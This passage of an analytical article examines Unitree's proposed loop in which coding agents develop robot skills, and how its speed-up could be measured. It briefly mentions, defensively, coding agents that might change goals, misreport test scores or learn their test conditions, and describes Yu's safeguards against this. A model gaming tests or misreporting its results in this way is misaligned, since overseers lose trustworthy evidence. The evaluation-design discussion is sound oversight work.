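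| Steps to go (Ghasemipour and colleagues) | The policy | People; software picks the instructions | A frozen copy of the model | From 62–63% to 87–88% | Demonstrations, supervision, some resets |
| Fleet practice (Yu and colleagues) | One policy per task | People | Human labels | From 81.0% to 97.3% | Earlier corrections, labels, resets, repairs |
| Shared fleet policy (*Learning while Deploying*) | One policy for eight tasks | People | Success or failure at the end | From 0.76 to 0.95 | Corrections, supervision, scoring of tests |
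| Unitree's loop | The training or control code, and the policy it produces | Undisclosed, probably people | An AI model and people | Unpublished | Rules, constraints, tools, part of the scoring |

In the first four designs, the learning method stays the same throughout. This makes the results easier to trust, because any improvement must come from experience and not from an engineer changing the method partway through. A fixed method also limits what the robots can achieve. If the policy always fails because its camera cannot see the box, more attempts will not help, but a coding agent could change the inputs, add a sensor reading or choose another kind of policy.

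Practice also needs some successes to build on. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 5% success rate, 300 attempts will typically include about 15 successes. At 0.1%, there is only a 26% chance of even one. The policies in these studies mostly started well above that, often at 60% or more. Steps-to-go rewards reduce this problem by giving credit for partial progress, and human corrections avoid it by showing the robot what to do. Neither helps much if the robot cannot begin the task.

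A good starting policy greatly reduces the practice a robot needs. The experiments with known running times used between 16 and 660 robot-hours, while the simulated G1 that learned an energy-saving walk from scratch used the equivalent of more than 2,000 hours. Practising on physical robots is practical for handling objects largely because the VLA's initial actions are already roughly right.

### A coding agent that chooses and tunes the method

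The two approaches can work together. A fixed method would improve the policy from its attempts, and between rounds a coding agent would decide whether to keep, adjust or replace that method. All of these methods are published, and Unitree's agent is supposed to search for recent papers, so it might well propose one without prompting.

For the box-carrying task, the agent could start with a VLA that succeeds most of the time and improve it with RECAP, having 20 robots make 50 attempts each. The value function would then give the agent more information than a final score. If V usually drops when the hands close on the box, the agent could ask an operator for corrections to that step. If V drops while the robot is walking, the agent could train the body controller further in simulation. If V stays high while the box falls, the value function is probably wrong, and the agent should have people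 check the recordings before it changes anything.

In ENPIRE, the project with eight two-armed stations, Xiao and colleagues tested something close to this. They let the agents choose between several ways of improving a policy, including imitation, reinforcement learning (on stored recordings or during practice), and hand-written rules that call other software tools. Their near-perfect results are good evidence that an agent can pick a suitable method and get it to work on fixed arms.

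An agent would have many settings to tune. Yu and colleagues tried several for phone packing with 16 robots, and some mattered more than the size of the fleet. Increasing the fleet from 16 robots to 96 added less than 12 points to the success rate. Sending the updated policy to the robots every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75% when it was sent every 100 steps. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each matching clip cut success to 57.5%, which could easily lead an engineer to conclude that the whole method was useless.

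Testing such settings on physical robots takes a lot of robot time, however. If each of the 16 robots practised for as long as those in the 96-robot run, one setting would take about 110 robot-hours, plus 120 trials to measure the result. Seven settings would take about 770 robot-hours, more than the 96-robot run itself. Some differences are also too small to be sure of. One setting, which controls how long the system retains past failures, gave 86.7% at one value and 82.5% at another. With 120 trials each, that gap could be chance, so an agent that relied on it might choose a value that is no better than the other.

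Stored recordings could reduce the time needed on robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, training on existing recordings gave 12 of the 19 points of improvement. An agent could use such data to compare many methods overnight, then use the robots to test only the two or three that look best. Those tests would still have to be done properly, because a method that does well on old recordings may do badly once the new policy starts making different mistakes.

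The agent can also store what it learns in programs instead of a neural network. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a November project from Peking University and the Chinese robot maker EngineAI, coding agents explore tasks on a physical robot, record what happened, and save working code as skills for later tasks. The finished programs run without an agent making decisions, and they succeeded in an average of 91.1% of trials across eight real tasks. Wang's descriptions of Unitree's system don't say whether it has this kind of lasting memory. A VLA that has improved through practice could be one of the skills in such a library, with the agent writing code for the parts of a task that need exact rules and the VLA controlling the last few millimetres of movement.

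## How much faster development could become, and how to measure it

Wang presents the loop mainly as a way to develop robots faster. Karimov says its ultimate goal is an automated cycle that could speed up the development of robot algorithms exponentially, and Wang has compared it to a snowball. These are strong claims, because the pace keeps rising only if each round makes the next one quicker. A tool that halves the time for every skill would double the pace of development once, and the pace would then stay there.

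### Where the acceleration would come from

Wang argues that development could speed up because of better foundation models, more kinds of data, and the test results and skills that Unitree would gain from each robot it deploys.

Only the last of these, data from more robots, could reinforce itself. Better robots would sell in larger numbers, and the extra robots would supply data for further improvement. Foundation models improve whether or not Unitree runs its loop, and an agent that learns to combine several kinds of data gains from doing so only once.

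Progress in foundation models is still the best-supported part of the argument. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, a newer Claude model cut the programming time from hours to minutes. But a strong model does not work equally well in all agent software. In one ENPIRE test, Xiao and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own software, the same model in OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. Opus 4.7 in Codex was the least efficient combination, and GPT-5.5 in Codex was the fastest. Unitree may therefore have to adjust its tools whenever it changes models.

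ENPIRE also provides some evidence that skills can accumulate. After the agents had learned to insert pins, they wrote a summary of what had worked. New agents received that summary before learning to seat a graphics card in its socket, and they reached a high success rate. The two tasks are similar, so it is unclear from this result whether notes on pin insertion would help a robot with a very different task, such as making a bed.

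### A skill that takes ten days

Suppose a new skill takes a team ten days: six of coding and tuning, one of simulation and three of tests on a physical robot. If coding becomes c times faster and the tests r times faster, the total is

T = 6/c + 1 + 3/r days

Coding ten times faster cuts the total to 4.6 days. Even instant coding would leave four days. To reduce the total much further, Unitree also has to shorten the tests. Running them on ten robots at once brings the total to 1.9 days.

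| Case | Coding and tuning | Simulation | Robot tests | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, one robot | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Coding ten times faster | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Ten robots as well | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Ten robots, but tests only 2.5 times faster | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Ten robots, three times as many versions to try | 0.6 | 3 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The fourth case is a rough guess based on ENPIRE, where eight stations finished the block-sliding task about 2.5 times as fast as one. The fifth assumes that the agent has poorer judgement than an engineer and makes up for it by trying more versions. With only one robot, that agent would need 12.6 days and be slower than the people it replaced.

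The example also leaves out the time needed to record demonstrations. If that takes operators two days and nothing speeds it up, the total falls from 12 days to 3.9. This makes development about three times as fast, compared with five times in the 1.9-day case.

It also shows how hard it would be for each skill to keep speeding up the next. If each finished skill left behind code that cut the coding time for the next one by 10%, the total would fall from 1.9 days to 1.5 after ten skills, with coding taking 0.2 days. After a thousand skills, the total would still be 1.3 days, because simulation and testing would take as long as before. A library of past work would have to reduce simulation and testing time too, for instance by supplying a grasp that Unitree has already tested thoroughly.

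### What faster coding did for software

Software developers have had AI coding tools for several years, so their output gives some idea of what happens when only one stage of development speeds up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compares how the two developers' output changed.

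| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The increase shrank at every stage toward a finished product. Four large app marketplaces showed a similar pattern, with more new apps overall but no increase in total use.

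Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which people still have to review and release what AI helps to write. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the later stages. In a simplified version with equal weights, output is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is the human effort that follows. Both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Ten times as much code raises Y to only 1.26, and a thousand times as much adds almost nothing more.

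The ten-day example is more optimistic than the software model because it assumes that the team starts testing as soon as the code is ready. In the software model, the effort put into later stages stays fixed while the code waiting for them accumulates. Unitree would be in that position if its agent wrote ten times as many versions and the same few people had to reset the robots and check the scores. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises moving people to the stages that delay the others. For Unitree, that would mean having some programmers become test engineers.

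Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, and robotics could do better or worse. A robot company can automate much of its testing, as AutoEval's self-resetting stations show, whereas an app developer cannot automate public interest in a new app. On the other hand, software runs as soon as someone copies it to a computer, while a robot that falls during testing may need a person to pick it up.

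### Why the pace could slow

Wang said in November that automated self-improvement has progressed more slowly in robotics than in large AI models. One likely reason is that a physical test takes as long as the movement being tested. Using more robots speeds up independent tests, but it can't shorten a test of whether a motor overheats after eight hours. When an experiment depends on the result of the last one, the agent still has to wait for that result.

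Gains also shrink once the easy improvements have been made. In ENPIRE's pin-insertion run, the largest gain was 10.8 percentage points, while two later ideas, changing the amount of data in each training step and compensating for errors in the controller, added only 0.9 and 1.3 points. The later gains were small partly because success was already near 100%, and going from 98% to 99% still halves the number of failures. But Unitree would need to run just as many tests to find a small improvement as a large one, and probably more to confirm it.

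Unitree also relies on a foundation model that belongs to another company, which could raise the price, restrict access or retire a version that Unitree has built its tools around. Unitree has its own research to fall back on. According to RTHK (2026), Wang said in August that the company puts more money and staff into world models than into anything else, but also that it is "lagging behind" in the real-world use of physical AI models.

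### Wang's changing forecasts

Wang's goal is for robots to complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, which he calls their "ChatGPT moment". His estimate of when this will happen has changed quickly.

| Date of remark | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Five years at the latest | By 2030 |
| 20 August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | 2028 to 2036 |
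| 12 October 2026 | One to two years | 2027 to 2028 |
| 22 October 2026 | One to two years, or two to three if progress is slow | 2027 to 2029 |

The latest date in the forecast moved from 2036 to 2028 in less than eight weeks. Wang's main reason was GPT-6, which he said had greatly improved understanding across the industry. At the Shanghai fair, he said his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough", according to China Daily. He also had hopes for GPT-7, but TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* quotes him as saying only that "it's possible" such a model could solve the problem next year.

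The October forecasts may also refer to an easier goal. In 邱's account of the Hangzhou speech, Wang expects a major breakthrough in physical AI within one to three years, but completing 80% of tasks is a longer-term aim. He hopes Unitree's robots will enter ordinary homes by the end of 2026 or in 2027 and tidy rooms on request. In the same speech, he said new technologies usually take five to ten years to spread widely after a breakthrough, and gave the internet as an example. The two timelines are compatible if only a few early customers have the robots at first.

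GPT-6 is a good reason to shorten the forecast, but it supports only part of the new one. Wang says that large models still make mistakes when a robot uses its hands, and GPT-6 Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece fits this. For the shortest forecast to come true, the next model or two would have to become good at using a robot's hands, which the current one does badly. The models are improving fast enough that this could happen, but a robot painting a picture is weak evidence that it will.

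Qianlong reports that analysts at the bank JP Morgan think value in the humanoid business is moving from the robot's body to its "brain", and that Unitree must prove it can create value there. Wang's optimism about GPT-7 strengthens this objection. If OpenAI's model solved the problem for everyone, the breakthrough could arrive on time and still leave Unitree supplying only the bodies, although cheap, reliable bodies might still be a good business.

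The forecasts are also hard to check because accounts of the 80% measure differ. One version requires a robot to complete 80% of tasks in 80% of places, so a robot that completed none elsewhere could pass with an overall success rate of 64% (0.8 × 0.8). 高's version is much stricter, requiring the robot to complete about 80% of everyday tasks in any unfamiliar place. Neither version includes a time limit, so a robot that took hours to clear a table could pass.

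### A test of the loop

Unitree could test the loop long before its robots reach that standard. People outside the project would write 40 tasks, such as carrying a box or loading a dishwasher, and set the rules for success, time limits and retries. The loop would develop skills for 20 of the tasks in a random order, because the later tasks might otherwise be easier. The other 20 would stay hidden until a final test. Each finished skill would also be tested in rooms and with objects that were not used in training.

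*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes software rules for keeping such a test reliable. Yu, an independent researcher, built a system in which coding agents train and test robot policies without an operator. The agents cannot change the goal, and the system reads the test results directly instead of relying on the agents' reports. Retraining a policy voids its score, and the final test stays locked until the end. Unless a new version's improvement is well beyond the margin of error, the system checks it further before replacing the best version. With 100 trials of each version, a rise from 80 successes to 90 would need further checks.

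In Yu's tests of these decision rules, the stricter threshold reduced false improvements from between 0.005 and 0.021 per run to 0.001, but it did not make the system good at choosing the best version. Yu measured only one series of training versions, in simulation, and the last version's success rate was 5.6 to 10 percentage points higher than that of any version chosen by test scores. Unitree also plans to keep whichever versions do well, so it should test its chosen version against the most recent one.

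**Human hours.** Unitree should count all the work that people do for each skill, including demonstrations, resets, scoring, repairs and safety checks as well as programming. It should report the cost of building the loop too. With S hours of set-up and h further hours per skill, the average for n skills is

S/n + h

If set-up takes 400 hours and each skill takes another 5, the average over 20 skills is 25 hours per skill. If engineers need 60 hours per skill, the loop takes less total work from the eighth skill on. But some of the set-up may have to be repeated, because each new task needs its own reset routine and success check, as in ENPIRE.

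For each of the first 20 skills, Unitree should record the success rate after every round and the days, robot-hours and computing used to reach it. A rising success rate within one skill shows that the agent can improve a policy. Showing that the loop itself is improving would require later skills to reach the same success rate with fewer rounds or less human work.

**At least one complete run should use the same version of the foundation model from beginning to end**, although Unitree will want to install better models as they appear. The agent software should also stay the same, since the choice of software affected the results in ENPIRE. The papers and open-source code that the agent can search should stay the same too. Otherwise, the loop could appear to learn when the agent had only found a method that another laboratory published during the test.

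Unitree could then separate the loop's own progress from the model's by running the final exam four times, with two models and with or without the agent's memory of the first 20 skills. These invented results show the average human hours per skill, excluding set-up:

| Model | Memory erased | Memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 30 |
| Newer model | 22 | 18 |

Unitree could truthfully announce that human work had fallen from 40 hours to 18, but the newer model alone would have cut it to 22. The loop's experience saves ten hours with the original model and only four with the newer one, which suggests that this experience partly makes up for weaknesses that better models don't have.

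Erasing the memory is practical if the agent stores it separately. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) describes a coding agent for robots that keeps its skills and lessons apart from the fixed instructions and the records of past runs. Xiao and colleagues cleared old data and policies before each new session. To carry experience over to another task, they gave the agents only the written summary.

To compare the loop with human engineers, a team of engineers should attempt the same 20 sealed tasks with the same starting policies and the same number of days, robot-hours and computers. They should also have the coding agents they normally use, because the real alternative to the loop is an engineer with AI tools. People who don't know which side produced each policy should judge the results. If the two sides were evenly matched, the loop would win 15 or more of the 20 tasks only about 2% of the time.

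The loop may not make development faster. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced programmers 19% slower, although other studies found gains of 35% to 40%. Today's agents are much better, but the loop also has to handle physical equipment and objects, such as motors, cameras and boxes on the floor.

### Which results would count as self-evolution

The loop could outperform the engineers without improving itself, so comparing the two is not enough to show that the system is self-evolving. If the twentieth skill takes as much human work as the first, the system has not improved itself, although Unitree has automated its development, which might be worth a lot of money.

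| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| With the model fixed, later skills need less human work and succeed at least as often, and erasing the memory removes the gain | The loop improves through its own experience |
| The loop beats the engineers, but later skills take as much work as earlier ones | Useful automation without self-evolution |
| Results improve only after Unitree installs a newer model | The improvement comes from another company |
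| Programming hours fall, but people spend as many extra hours on resets and scoring | The work has moved to other people |
| Skills succeed in the practice rooms but fail in new ones | The loop has learned its test conditions |

The result in the first row would support calling the system "self-evolving" in the modest sense that it learns from one task to the next. It would not show that the coding agent's underlying model had become more capable. To show that, Unitree would have to retrain the model on the loop's results and demonstrate that the retrained version did better on the sealed tasks with an empty memory.

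To support a claim of exponential progress, Unitree would also have to show that the time needed to develop a new skill keeps falling by about the same proportion. If the first skill took ten days and the tenth took five, the twentieth should take roughly 2.5 days and the thirtieth just over one. If the twentieth took four days instead, the loop would be improving but levelling off. Unitree could publish these times for a handful of simple skills well before it has 10,000 test robots.
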